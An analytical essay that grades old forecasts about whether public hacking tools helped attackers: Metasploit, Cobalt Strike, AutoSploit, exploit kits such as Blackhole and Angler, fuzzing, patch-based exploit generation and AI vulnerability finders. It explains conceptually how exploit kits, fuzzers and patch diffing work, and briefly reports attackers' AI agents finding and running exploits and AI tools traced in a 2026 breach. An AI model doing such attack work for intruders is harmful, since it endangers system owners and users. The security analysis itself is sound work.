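A later Swedish experiment supports this. *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* (Holm and Helgeson, 2026) tested four programs meant to carry out a whole intrusion by themselves, on a practice network of 56 machines with no antivirus software. One of them, Deep Exploit, chooses and launches Metasploit exploits automatically. It made about 2,000 failed attempts and compromised nothing, even though Metasploit contained exploits that would have worked on some of the machines. Lore, a program from the researchers' own agency, compromised 97% of the machines on average, most of them within about three hours. Lore also relies on public techniques, including most of Metasploit, but it combines them by breaking into one machine, collecting passwords there, and using them to reach the next.

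Holm and Helgeson acknowledged that the network resembled ones Lore had encountered before, which gave it an advantage. But both programs could use Metasploit's exploits, so the difference between 0% and 97% came mostly from how they chose the next step. Beginners lack the knowledge to make that choice, and Metasploit does not supply it. Lore can choose the steps for them, but its code is not public.

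### Who adopted the public tools

Skilled attackers took up public tools in large numbers. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, mapped the use of 129 open-source attack tools by criminal and state groups. He compiled dozens of the code libraries in many ways and searched for the resulting patterns in the malware database of his employer, the security company Intezer. He found borrowing that earlier reports had missed and concluded that a growing number of groups relied on open-source projects. The most popular projects were libraries for hiding code inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely, according to PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*. Both are most useful to someone who is building malware or is already inside a network.

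Cobalt Strike is the clearest case of an attack framework that spread among attackers. Penetration testers license this commercial product, first released in 2012, to imitate a skilled intruder. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes how intruders buy such software, steal it, or crack trial versions. Mandiant found Cobalt Strike in over a quarter of its investigations in 2021. By 2025 the share had fallen to 2%.

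Attackers' use of Cobalt Strike supported the critics' predictions in 2021, but by 2025 it had fallen enough that their concern might have seemed exaggerated. Microsoft and Fortra, the product's owner, won a US court order against cracked copies in 2023, and police action followed in 2024. Defenders had also become good at recognising the tool. These measures probably account for some of the fall, but many attackers moved to rival frameworks or ordinary remote-support software, so the fall doesn't show that attacks became harder by the same proportion.

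### The dispute over publishing attack tools

Critics of publishing attack tools say it saves attackers development work that would otherwise slow them down. Supporters say it trains new researchers and lets defenders test themselves against current methods. Litvak noted that neither side had much evidence despite years of argument. His own map shows that attackers use public tools, but not what they would have done without them.

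Much of the argument depends on that last point. Litchfield, despite Slammer, thought that without Metasploit "the bad guys would be writing their own tools anyway", which would leave defenders without such tools. Moore told Fisher that most of Metasploit's exploits were based on code already in circulation, and that when his team published first, it sometimes found that criminals had had their own version for some time. This argument is plausible for skilled groups but weaker for everyone else. Moore's account is also hard to reconcile with his announcement of version 2.0, which advertised exploits that nobody else had made public.

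By 2012, Lindstrom had refined his argument. He granted that any one organisation could reduce its risk by testing itself with Metasploit, but held that everyone's combined risk rose, because attackers could act before most organisations had time to patch. If he was right, satisfied customers are no evidence that publication helps overall, because the harm falls on organisations that don't test themselves. Marcus Ranum, a security executive, had once thought that Metasploit "absolutely increases risk", but by then he saw attack and defence as evolving together, with each new tool pushing owners to strengthen systems they would otherwise have neglected.

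In 2004 Moore was adding markers to Metasploit to help security products recognise its attacks, but in 2006 he was preparing a component to hide attacks on browsers from those products. Germany outlawed hacking tools in 2007. Moore later said that the countries with the strictest rules had become less aware of security, but he gave no figures.

As a compromise, the Kenna analysts recommended publishing exploit code only after owners have had time to install the patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities, had just adopted a version of this, waiting an extra 30 days before releasing full details.

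### AutoSploit and the feared rush of 2018

On 31 January 2018 a Twitter user called VectorSEC released AutoSploit, about 400 lines of code that connected Metasploit to Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. AutoSploit took targets from Shodan and automatically ran Metasploit's exploits against them. It appeared to directly address one of the two difficulties Fisher had noted in 2005, finding vulnerable machines.

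In SecurityWeek's *AutoSploit*, Chris Morales, head of security analytics at Vectra Networks, predicted "a rash of new IoT DOS, cryptocurrency mining, and general debauchery". (IoT, the internet of things, means connected devices such as cameras, and DOS means denial of service.) The researcher Amit Serper warned against letting script kiddies take over hundreds of thousands of devices. The well-known security writer Richard Bejtlich saw "no legitimate reason" for the release. Help Net Security's *AutoSploit* (2018) predicted that script kiddies would "rush to take advantage".

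Others were unconcerned. Jarno Niemela, of the antivirus company F-Secure, said that the tool changed little and that his son had learned Metasploit at age ten. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, had given talks on a similar combination almost ten years earlier, and nobody had seemed to care. A code review in Ars Technica's *Threat or menace?* found that the tool worked poorly and that a couple of shorter scripts would do better. The article also said that Bejtlich had been alarmed by Shodan in 2009 and had predicted that it would disappear, but by 2018 Shodan was selling subscriptions.

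Nobody seems to have publicly traced a notable attack to AutoSploit. Brown, Lin and Rudis (2018), in *Quarterly Threat Report*, reviewed the incidents that Rapid7 investigated for its customers from January to March 2018. The most common were suspicious logins, phishing, malware and cryptocurrency mining, and phishing and stolen passwords caused the two busiest periods. Rapid7 had a reason not to publicize a wave of Metasploit attacks because it owns Metasploit, but other companies had good reason to report one.

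Attacks on connected devices later rose. F-Secure's decoy machines recorded twelve times as many attack events in the first half of 2019 as in the first half of 2018, according to Digiworld's *Attacks using IoT devices and Windows SMB escalate in 2019*. Much of the increase was in traffic to Telnet, an old system for logging in remotely. Malware such as Mirai, which dates from 2016, spreads over Telnet by trying factory-set passwords and needs neither Shodan nor Metasploit. Morales was right to predict trouble for such devices, but AutoSploit does not appear to have caused it.

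In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case closer to what the critics had feared, in which an attacker's AI agent looked for vulnerabilities, downloaded public exploit code and tried it on targets.

### Grades

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lindstrom (2004): hardly any serious users | Miss | Metasploit became a standard tool for professionals |
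| Lindstrom (2004): thousands of beginners doing harm | Open | Nobody counted break-ins by beginners, though the 2017 test suggests that most attempts would fail |
| Forrester (2004): attacks explode once exploits are easy to run | Partial hit | Public code goes with far more attacks, but how much it causes is uncertain |
| Fendley (2004), reporting speculation: a noticeable increase within months | Open | CERT's totals had ended |
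| Northcutt (2004): no real change | Miss | Criminal and state groups came to rely on public attack tools |
| Moore (2004): working exploits make owners patch sooner | Miss | No measurable gain in repair times |
| Bejtlich (2009): Shodan will disappear | Miss | It became an established business |
| Morales (2018): a rash of attacks from AutoSploit | Miss | No measurable effect |
| Niemela (2018): AutoSploit changes little | Partial hit | Right so far, but he gave no date |

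Northcutt's grade is the most debatable. He was talking about one release of one tool, and he was right that capable attackers could already write exploits. The evidence against him comes from later years and mostly involves other tools, especially Cobalt Strike. A stricter grader could leave his forecast unresolved, because nobody measured how much work Metasploit saved attackers in 2004.

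## Did exploit kits make hacking a mass service?

In Holm and Sommestad's test, a simulated novice who attacked servers nearly always failed. Criminals in the late 2000s found that ordinary people's web browsers were easier to attack. An exploit kit is criminal software, often rented, that automatically infects the computers of people who visit a web page. WebAttacker appeared in 2006 with exploits for seven known flaws and first sold for $15 (Prince, 2011, *How Attack Toolkits Impact the Cyber-Underground*). MPack, released the same year, cost $700 to $1,000 and included a year of customer support (CGISecurity, 2007). In June 2007, criminals using MPack took over more than 10,000 websites in 72 hours (The Register, 2007).

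### How the business worked

The developer wrote the kit and kept adding exploits. Like other users of public exploit code such as Metasploit's, developers seldom wrote exploits from scratch. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports that an analysis of 18 exploits in the 20 leading kits traced the crucial code in each to a security researcher, a security company's blog or an earlier espionage attack.

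Customers then bought or rented the kit. Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012) found in *Manufacturing Compromise* that a licence to run the Phoenix kit on one web domain cost $400 in late 2009 and at least $2,200 two years later. Blackhole, a kit that appeared in 2010, also came as a ready-made server, at prices from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month. Its developer handled the hosting, domain names and updates.

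The customer also needed visitors, and other criminals supplied them by hacking legitimate websites or placing malicious advertisements. These sites and advertisements silently sent each visitor's browser through a chain of pages to the kit. The kit identified the browser and its plug-ins (add-on programs such as Flash and Java) and tried an exploit that matched them. If the exploit worked, the kit installed the customer's malware, which might steal bank passwords, send spam or lock the victim's files for ransom. Some customers sold control of the infected machine to someone else.

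Infections were cheap. One traffic service paid its suppliers between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits, and screenshots from Blackhole's control panel showed it infecting 9–14% of visitors. At those rates, the traffic for one infection cost about three cents or less, not counting the kit's rent or the traffic service's profit. MPack's seller had claimed a success rate of 45–50%, according to an analysis that the SANS Internet Storm Center reprinted, but he was advertising the kit and had reason to exaggerate.

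Exploit kits removed the need to find software flaws or write exploits. Marc Fossi of the antivirus company Symantec compared them to web-design programs, which let people build a site without knowing code. Customers still had to obtain malware, hide it from antivirus software, attract visitors and make money from infected computers without getting caught. They could pay for help with most of this. Blackhole's author charged $50 a month to disguise malware, and some traffic services handled everything except the malware itself. Help with making money from infections was harder to buy, and by 2011 the trade was attracting experts in money laundering, according to SecurityWeek's *Attack Toolkits Dominating the Threat Landscape*.

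### Forecasts that kits would spread

IBM's security researchers made the earliest clear forecast. They thought the malware industry was ready for rapid growth in "managed exploit providers", according to *IBM X-Force Says For-Profit Cyber Attacks to Increase in 2007* (Woodie, 2007). Channel Daily News reported that they expected attacks on browsers to keep rising in 2007, partly because of this new "exploits as a service" industry.

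IBM's researchers were right about the year. ABC News' *Malware is Getting Smarter, IBM Warns* described how, by mid-2007, criminals could lease an exploit to test it before buying. PCQuest (2008) reported that the researchers had traced most of the browser exploits they saw that year to kits. IBM's other evidence is weaker. Its *Trends in cybercrime and online threats* (2008) put the share of attackers who camouflaged their browser attacks at nearly 100% by the end of 2007, up from "a small percentage" in 2006. But a year earlier, IBM had said that about half of malicious sites were already camouflaging their attacks in 2006. The two figures may count different things, and both come from IBM, which was judging its own prediction.

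Experts disagreed about who the customers for exploit kits would be. In Information Security magazine (2007), the security specialist Lenny Zeltser wrote that teenage script kiddies were giving way to skilled professionals. In *"Cyber Crime Toolkits" Hit the News* (Schneier on Security, 2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier thought that a market of profit-seeking criminals was new, though ready-made attack tools were not. In January 2011 Stephen Trilling, a senior vice president at Symantec, said that kits made it relatively easy for "even a malicious novice" to attack, so he expected more crime and a greater chance that the average user would become a victim.

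Symantec blocked 36% more web attacks per day in 2011 than in 2010, according to figures that TechPowerUp reproduced. This fits Trilling's forecast, but the forecast was easy to make because web attacks had already risen 93% in 2010, according to Network Computing's *Sophisticated Targeting, Spike In Web Attacks Highlight Symantec Threat Report*. Neither figure shows how many victims there were or how many of the attackers were novices. Symantec attributed 61% of web threats to kits, but it included Zeus, which is a toolkit for building malware that steals from bank accounts and not an exploit kit in the sense used here.

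### What Grier and colleagues measured

The best measurement came from Grier and colleagues, a team from Google and several universities. They had no kit-blocking product to promote in the paper, though much of their data came from Google's own warning service, Safe Browsing, which visits suspicious pages with a real browser and records what happens. It provided 77,353 web addresses that led to attacks in the spring of 2012 and the 4,967 distinct malicious programs that those attacks installed. The team collected another 5,341 programs by repeatedly visiting servers known to run Blackhole or Phoenix.

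The researchers ran the programs on isolated Windows machines and grouped them by behaviour, such as which sites they contacted and what they displayed on the screen. Analysts then matched the groups to known malware families. The researchers identified each kit by its web addresses, whose format stayed the same from one customer to the next. They used only Google's data to calculate each kit's share, because the second collection would have exaggerated the shares of Blackhole and Phoenix.

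Most of the domains where victims' journeys began were legitimate sites that had been hacked. Of all the starting domains, 47% led to a known kit. Blackhole accounted for 28% and its nearest rival, Incognito, for 10%. Another 49% led directly to a malicious program, and the researchers could not tell whether a kit was involved, so the kits' true share was between about half and nearly all. The paper's summary attributes 92% of the malicious addresses to nine kits, but that figure appears to include the direct links.

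The attacks installed 32 malware families. The researchers found only six families in malicious email attachments, and most of those attachments were worms left over from years before. Not all of the 32 families depended on kits. Known kits installed 11 of the 17 that drew the most traffic. Blackhole delivered the widest range of families, which suggests that many groups were using it.

These servers were hard to block. The typical domain that hosted an exploit lasted two and a half hours, while the hacked sites that sent it visitors had been active for a median of 44 days. Grier and colleagues warned that if one kit disappeared, many others could take its place.

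### Blackhole and Angler

Blackhole dominated the exploit kit market through 2012 and into early 2013, according to Naked Security, a blog by the security company Sophos. In October 2013 Russian police arrested its author, Dmitry Fedotov, who called himself Paunch, and about a dozen associates. Krebs on Security (2013) reported that he had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. A court later sentenced him to seven years in a penal colony.

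Those two numbers are hard to reconcile, because Blackhole rented for $500 to $700 a month and $50,000 would be a month's rent from only 70 to 100 customers. The thousand may include former customers, or the income may be only Fedotov's own share. Either way, Blackhole had victims on a mass scale but too few users to count as a mass service for hackers.

Shortly after the arrest, Fedotov's former partner announced a $450,000 budget to buy browser exploits for a new kit. Several kits competed for Blackhole's customers, and Angler eventually won. In October 2015, Nick Biasini of Cisco's threat research team, Talos, estimated that a single Angler operator was making more than $30 million a year from ransomware.

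The estimate started from the logs of one control server, which monitored 147 go-between servers over a month. Each go-between lasted about a day. Security Affairs gave the daily figures:

| Stage | People or machines per day |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 90,000 |
| Served an exploit | 9,000 |
| Infected | 3,600 |
| Given ransomware | 2,232 |
| Paid, at an assumed rate of 2.9% | about 65 |

Multiplying 65 payers per server by 147 servers gives roughly 9,500 payments a month. At an average ransom of $300, that is $34 million a year. Talos believed that this operator ran about half of Angler, so it rounded the figure down to $30 million and doubled it to get $60 million for the whole kit. Nobody had seen the payments, and the payment rate came from another source.

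The same method gives about 530,000 infections a month for this one operator. Microsoft counted only about 100,000 a month for all of Angler in early 2016, according to a Microsoft post that Vulners republished. Microsoft's count was probably incomplete, and the periods differ, but Talos's revenue figure could easily be several times too high.

At the turn of 2016, exploit kits still seemed to be growing. Microsoft's encounters with them rose by more than a third between the third and fourth quarters of 2015, according to Help Net Security's *Exploit kits are the greatest danger for Windows users*. Early in 2016, Tech Monitor summarised Cisco's annual security report under the heading "AnglerEK is not going away".

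### Why no new kit replaced Angler

The Angler exploit kit was gone by early June 2016. The security company Proofpoint saw total exploit kit traffic fall by 96% between April and mid-June. In September, traffic was still 93% below its January level, according to Proofpoint's *Quarterly Threat Summary* (2016).

Russian police had just arrested a gang that used malware called Lurk to steal about $45 million from Russian banks. Biasini found that one account had registered about 85% of Lurk's control domains, as well as domains that served Angler. Angler vanished within a week of the arrests. The arrests very probably ended Angler, but SecurityWeek reported that its activity had been falling since early April. Its operators may have noticed the investigation, or business may already have been declining.

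Biasini predicted that all the threats that had disappeared would return. He pointed out that Blackhole's end had led to Angler, a more sophisticated kit, and expected the same to happen again. At first the evidence supported him, as customers moved to two rivals, Neutrino and RIG, which raised their prices. In the third quarter, RIG's share of kit traffic grew from 5% to 50%, but total traffic fell by another 65%.

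Police removed the leading kit in both 2013 and 2016, but a successor of similar size emerged only after the first removal, so arrests alone can't explain the lasting decline. One difference was that browsers were becoming harder to attack. Browser makers were restricting Flash, the software that kits targeted most often according to Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016), and Cisco's researchers expected those restrictions to reduce criminals' reliance on it. Early in 2016 Oracle announced that the next major version of Java would no longer plug into browsers, a change Krebs on Security welcomed as long overdue. Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. These changes were too gradual to cause a collapse within ten weeks, but they left any new kit with fewer weaknesses to exploit.

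Criminals could also use email, where they may not need an exploit if they can persuade someone to open a malicious attachment. The total volume of malicious email rose by 230% in the second quarter of 2016, led by messages with JavaScript attachments, according to SC Magazine. Messages with JavaScript attachments increased by another 69% in the third quarter. The growth began before Angler disappeared, so email was already competing with kits. But some of Angler's largest customers, including the distributors of the CryptXXX ransomware, moved to Neutrino first, which suggests they still preferred kits while a good one was available.

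Most likely, the arrests determined when the market collapsed, and safer browsers and cheap email attacks kept it from recovering. The figures can't show whether the browsers or the email attacks mattered more. The collapse did little for ransomware victims. Proofpoint counted 53% more ransomware families in the third quarter than in the second, even as kit traffic fell.

### What outlasted the kits

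Exploit kits were a major route of attack from about 2007 to 2016. They depended on the huge number of people browsing with flawed and outdated plug-ins, and they declined as such plug-ins became rarer. The practice of renting attack tools did not depend on those plug-ins. Developers now sell or rent phishing kits to customers who may lack strong technical skills, according to *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022). These kits produce fake login pages, and a convincing page can steal a password without exploiting any flaw in the browser. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits collected from 2020 to 2023 and found that few had advanced features.

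Hacked websites also remain useful to criminals. In attacks known as ClickFix, a page tricks visitors into running a malicious command, often by presenting it as a fix for a problem. In 2025, ClickFix was the entry method in 47% of the break-ins for which Microsoft's Defender Experts identified one, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026).

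Exploit kits made a partial return in 2026. *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days* (Arghire, 2026) described a kit that several espionage groups were using. Leaked iPhone kits were closer to the old criminal trade. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that attackers spread them through malicious advertisements and hacked websites to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Neither case yet shows a rental market as large as Blackhole's or Angler's.

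### Grades

The first two forecasts in the table are about whether kits would spread. The others are about what would happen once they had.

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (2007): exploit services spread and browser attacks rise that year | Partial hit | Right in direction and date, but IBM gave no measurable size |
| Trilling (2011): more crime and more victims | Partial hit | Web attacks rose, but he gave no size or date |
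| Grier and colleagues (2012): other kits can replace one that disappears | Partial hit | Angler replaced Blackhole, but no kit of similar size replaced Angler |
| Tech Monitor, on Cisco's report (2016): Angler is not going away | Miss | It vanished within months |
| Cisco (2016): criminals will rely less on Flash | Partial hit | Right, but with no size or date |
| Biasini (2016): new kits will fill Angler's place | Miss | Kit traffic did not recover |
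| Proofpoint (2016): a greater number and variety of kits | Open | Low traffic does not show how many kits were competing |

Biasini could object to his grade, because he wrote that the threats would come back "in some form or another". Necurs, a network of hijacked computers that had also gone quiet in June, did resume sending ransomware by email after about three weeks. But he specifically expected kits to repeat what had happened after Blackhole, which was his only precedent.

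## Did automated bug-finding help attackers more than defenders?

Fuzzers find new flaws, whereas Metasploit and the exploit kits packaged attacks on flaws that people had already found. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it crash, because a crash may reveal a vulnerability. Anyone can run a fuzzer on any software they have a copy of, so a software company and a criminal gang can in principle find the same flaws. Which of them gains more depends largely on who searches first and how quickly fixes reach users.

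### How a fuzzer works

By 2020 the most popular fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, were coverage-guided, which means that they track which parts of the target program each input reaches. To test an image viewer, such a fuzzer might start from a few small image files and repeat this loop, sometimes more than a thousand times a second:

1. Take a stored file and alter it at random, for example by changing a few bytes.
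2. Run the viewer on the altered file and record which branches of its code run.
3. Store the file for further alteration if it reached a new branch, or ran a familiar one noticeably more often. Otherwise throw it away.
4. If the viewer crashed, save the file so that a programmer can look for the cause.

Purely random files would rarely pass the viewer's first checks, such as whether the file is an image. The fuzzer keeps every file that gets a little further, so it can pass the checks one at a time and reach deeper code. Some memory errors do damage without causing a crash, so developers also use sanitizers, which add checks to the program to expose such errors, as Böhme and Cadar explain in *Fuzzing* (2020).

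Since December 2016, Google has used more than 25,000 machines to fuzz its own software and, through its OSS-Fuzz platform, many open-source projects. By 2020 it had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects, according to *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020). Not every bug is a vulnerability, but few attackers could have afforded a search on that scale.

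The available evidence is mostly against the fear that attackers would use the same fuzzers as defenders to find an endless supply of zero-days. That forecast can't be graded, because it is hard to find a named expert who made it with a date. Google's yearly counts of exploited zero-days show no surge. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that brokers pay more for exploits than they used to, despite better tools, and that a set of exploits for breaking into an iPhone can cost $9 million. If fuzzers had made zero-days plentiful, prices should have fallen. However, AISLE is a security vendor, and prices may have risen because phones became harder to attack or because more governments wanted to buy exploits.

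Neither the counts nor the prices show how attackers found the zero-days they used. An attack seldom reveals whether the attacker ran a fuzzer, read the code or bought the flaw. Google's analysts found an exception in May 2026, when they examined a zero-day exploit that criminals planned to use on many targets at once. The script contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). These clues are better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that AI found the flaw.

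### Why the next flaw costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk studied how many more flaws a fuzzer finds when it has more computing power. They ran LibFuzzer and AFL on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They didn't have thousands of machines for each test, so they simulated them. To simulate twice as many machines, they halved every recorded time. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly, so real fuzzing would need more computing power than the simulation suggests.

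They found that twice the machines will find the same flaws in half the time. Finding additional flaws in the same time is much harder, because each one multiplies the number of machines needed. Suppose that each doubling yields one new flaw. Then one more flaw takes 2 times the machines, ten more take 1,024 times, and twenty more take about a million times. In symbols, the number of additional flaws is roughly

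c × log₂(m)

where m is how many times more machines the fuzzer has and c is the number of new flaws per doubling. Reid (2020), in his notes on *Fuzzing*, repeats a comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get and each new one takes longer.

In an example from Böhme and Falk, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. To find five more, an attacker would need at least 250 million machines. An attacker with 5 million machines, twice Google's number, would have at most about a 15% chance of finding an unknown critical flaw.

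The 15% appears to be log 2 divided by log 100, the fraction of a hundredfold increase that one doubling covers on a log scale. If a hundredfold increase yields five flaws, a doubling should yield about 0.75 of a flaw on average (0.15 × 5). The 15% therefore makes more sense as the chance of finding any particular one of the five. Either way, the attacker is in a poor position, because he would have to outspend Google two to one to find, on average, less than one flaw.

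The extrapolation to millions of machines is much less certain than the pattern. Böhme and Falk counted vulnerabilities directly in only 25 programs, using the first minutes of each run. For the other programs, they counted crashes or newly reached code, and these counts followed the same pattern.

If the pattern holds at large scale, it favours a rich defender who searches first and fixes what it finds. It also explains why finding a flaw without fixing it is dangerous, since an attacker needs few machines to rediscover a flaw that Google has already found. Google's search therefore protects users only once they have the fix.

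The calculation also assumes that both sides use the same fuzzer. A different kind of tool may find flaws that the old one would almost never reach, and its first discoveries may again take little effort. AISLE notes that a decade of automated testing did not find every flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and argues that each improvement in tools exposes flaws that were previously out of reach.

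### When better tools help the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled an attacker and a defender searching for flaws in the same software. They concluded that as both invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. Extra effort helps the attacker find flaws the defender missed when the defender has searched only a little, but once both search thoroughly, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe also expected progress in AI to increase the number of flaws that people could discover.

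A simplified calculation shows the effect, and shows how much it depends on installing fixes. Suppose that a program has ten flaws and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender writes a fix for every flaw it finds, and the fix reaches a fraction q of machines. On a typical machine, the number of flaws the attacker can use is then, on average,

10 × p × (1 − qp)

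| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if every machine gets the fixes | Usable flaws if half the machines get them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 4.95 |

If every machine receives the fixes, the attacker does best at p = 50% and loses ground as the tools improve further, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. More generally, the attacker does best at p = 1/(2q), where q is the share of machines that receive the fixes. If that share is half or less, better tools keep helping the attacker.

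In practice, the two sides' searches are not independent, because both tend to find the easy flaws first, which helps defenders. Repair rates also vary enormously between products, as Kenna's data showed. The same fuzzer could therefore help defenders more on Chrome and attackers more on a neglected business server.

### Turning patches into exploits

The calculation also leaves out that releasing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which hurts defenders who are slow to install it. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues demonstrated in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could take advantage of that information. Programmers often repair a flaw by adding a check that rejects dangerous inputs, so an input that fails the new check will probably harm the old version.

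The system compared the old and new versions of a program to find checks that the new version had added. It worked out the conditions an input had to meet to reach a check and fail it, then used a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to produce such an input. It then ran the old version on that input to confirm that something went wrong.

They illustrated this with a program that takes a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a total of 2³² or more wraps round to almost zero and the program reserves far too little memory. Only three of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs cause this (2³² − 3, 2³² − 2 and 2³² − 1), so random guessing would take a long time to hit one. The patch adds a check that the total is larger than the input, and the solver can find the three inputs by solving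 for values that fail this check.

Brumley and colleagues tried the method on five Microsoft programs with serious flaws and succeeded with all five, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. They defined an exploit broadly, as any input that made the program break a safety rule, even if the attacker could only crash it.

They forecast from this that whoever received a patch first could potentially break into most of the machines still waiting for it. It took about 24 hours for 80% of computers to even check Windows Update for a new patch, and the Slammer worm had shown that an exploit could reach most vulnerable machines in minutes. They urged an immediate rethink of how vendors distributed patches.

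Errata Security responded in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that the system automated only the quickest of five steps. After finding an input that triggers the flaw, an attacker still has to work out how to deliver it in a network message or a file, which the company considered the hardest part. The attacker then has to turn a crash into control of the machine, which could take days, and adapt the exploit to different versions of the target.

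When the discoverers of the flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to publish details, Errata's blogger compared the patch with the old code himself to write detection rules. Criminal groups in China and eastern Europe did the same for their own purposes. He thought somebody would probably have a working exploit for a major flaw within a day of the patch. On this view, Brumley and colleagues were right to worry about slow patching, but their tool added little to the danger.

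Errata seems to have been right for years afterwards. In *PhD Thesis*, a summary of his doctoral work on generating exploits, Heelan recalls that before 2016 automatic systems mainly handled one fairly simple kind of memory error. He doubted that their design could cope with more complex flaws or with modern protections. The later fall of average time-to-exploit below zero doesn't support the 2008 forecast, because an attacker who strikes before a patch exists can't have derived the exploit from the patch.

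### Claude Mythos and the comparison with SATAN

Language models can now help with several of Errata's five steps, because they can read code and write exploits as well as look for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos Preview model to search important software for vulnerabilities. The model's ability to help attackers had caused considerable alarm, and Anthropic restricted access to it. By late May the project had helped find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI, though that figure doesn't show how many were fixed. Developers had presumably fuzzed some of this software for years, so the total is consistent with the idea that a new kind of tool makes flaws easy to find again.

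The PHP Foundation (2026), which maintains the programming language behind about 70% of websites, said projects like Glasswing are meant to prepare software for a time when such tools are easier to get. This is a reasonable use of Böhme and Falk's result, because if trusted defenders find and repair the easiest flaws to find first, later users of the same tool will have to work harder to find others.

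Pessimists Archive compared Mythos with SATAN to suggest that fear of such tools is old and often exaggerated. It also pointed out that Mythos can repair flaws, which SATAN could not, and that only a chosen few could have Mythos, whereas SATAN was available to every administrator. Farmer had mocked the idea that powerful tools, like magic swords, should be reserved for "the computer gods".

The comparison between SATAN and Mythos is weaker than it looks because they find different things. SATAN looked for well-known mistakes on particular machines, and an administrator who ran it could usually correct them the same day. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software that millions of people use. Giving it to everyone at once would let attackers start exploiting those flaws before any patch existed. A period of restricted access can therefore help with these flaws in a way that it could not have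 helped with the mistakes SATAN found.

Farmer's other objection, that restriction would not last, is still persuasive. In July 2026 Adam Kues, of the security company Searchlight Cyber, described using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to build an exploit for the core of WordPress, the popular website software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that the model was available to paying ChatGPT customers. One success doesn't prove that the model equalled Mythos, but it suggests that restricting a single company's model can give defenders months, and probably not years. The benefit depends on how many repairs they finish in that time.

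### WordPress in July, PHP in October

The WordPress flaws, which Searchlight Cyber called WP2Shell, were easy to exploit. An anonymous visitor could take over a standard site with no add-ons. Searchlight Cyber published its advisory on 17 July. Field Effect's *WordPress wp2shell attacks escalate following public PoC release* (2026) reports that by 21 July attackers were stealing credentials and installing hidden control pages on real sites. It also reports that scanning for vulnerable sites had expanded rapidly after someone released working exploit code.

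PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP itself, threatened far more sites but did less visible damage. In the first flaw, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave half-finished data in memory, which PHP later treated as valid, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Random testing would probably not hit the limit at that moment often. An earlier audit of PHP included building new fuzzers for OSS-Fuzz (PHP Architect, 2025), but the flaws were still there in 2026.

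Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) reports that researchers saw several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team called Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits. At least in this case, AI helped by showing that a neglected bug was dangerous. Even then, a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus delayed work on one flaw for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

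The maintainers privately supplied fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October, but word leaked early. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. The security company OffSeq saw the first suspicious request on its decoy servers about 16 hours before the patch. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the decoys recorded attempts from only nine addresses over two days, and the decoys were too simple for any attempt to succeed.

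The day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts across its much larger network. Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (2026) that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts, although Japanese banks had gone offline. CISA confirmed exploitation on 26 October, but its definition includes failed attempts on decoys, so this did not by itself mean that attackers had taken over anyone's server. Alspach found in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) that the feared mass exploitation had not yet happened.

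Stronger evidence of break-ins arrived within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, described a campaign it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed them to 240 targets by country and software version, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of these, they only installed a way to return later. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream found traces of Anthropic's Claude Code and of two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek and Kimi.

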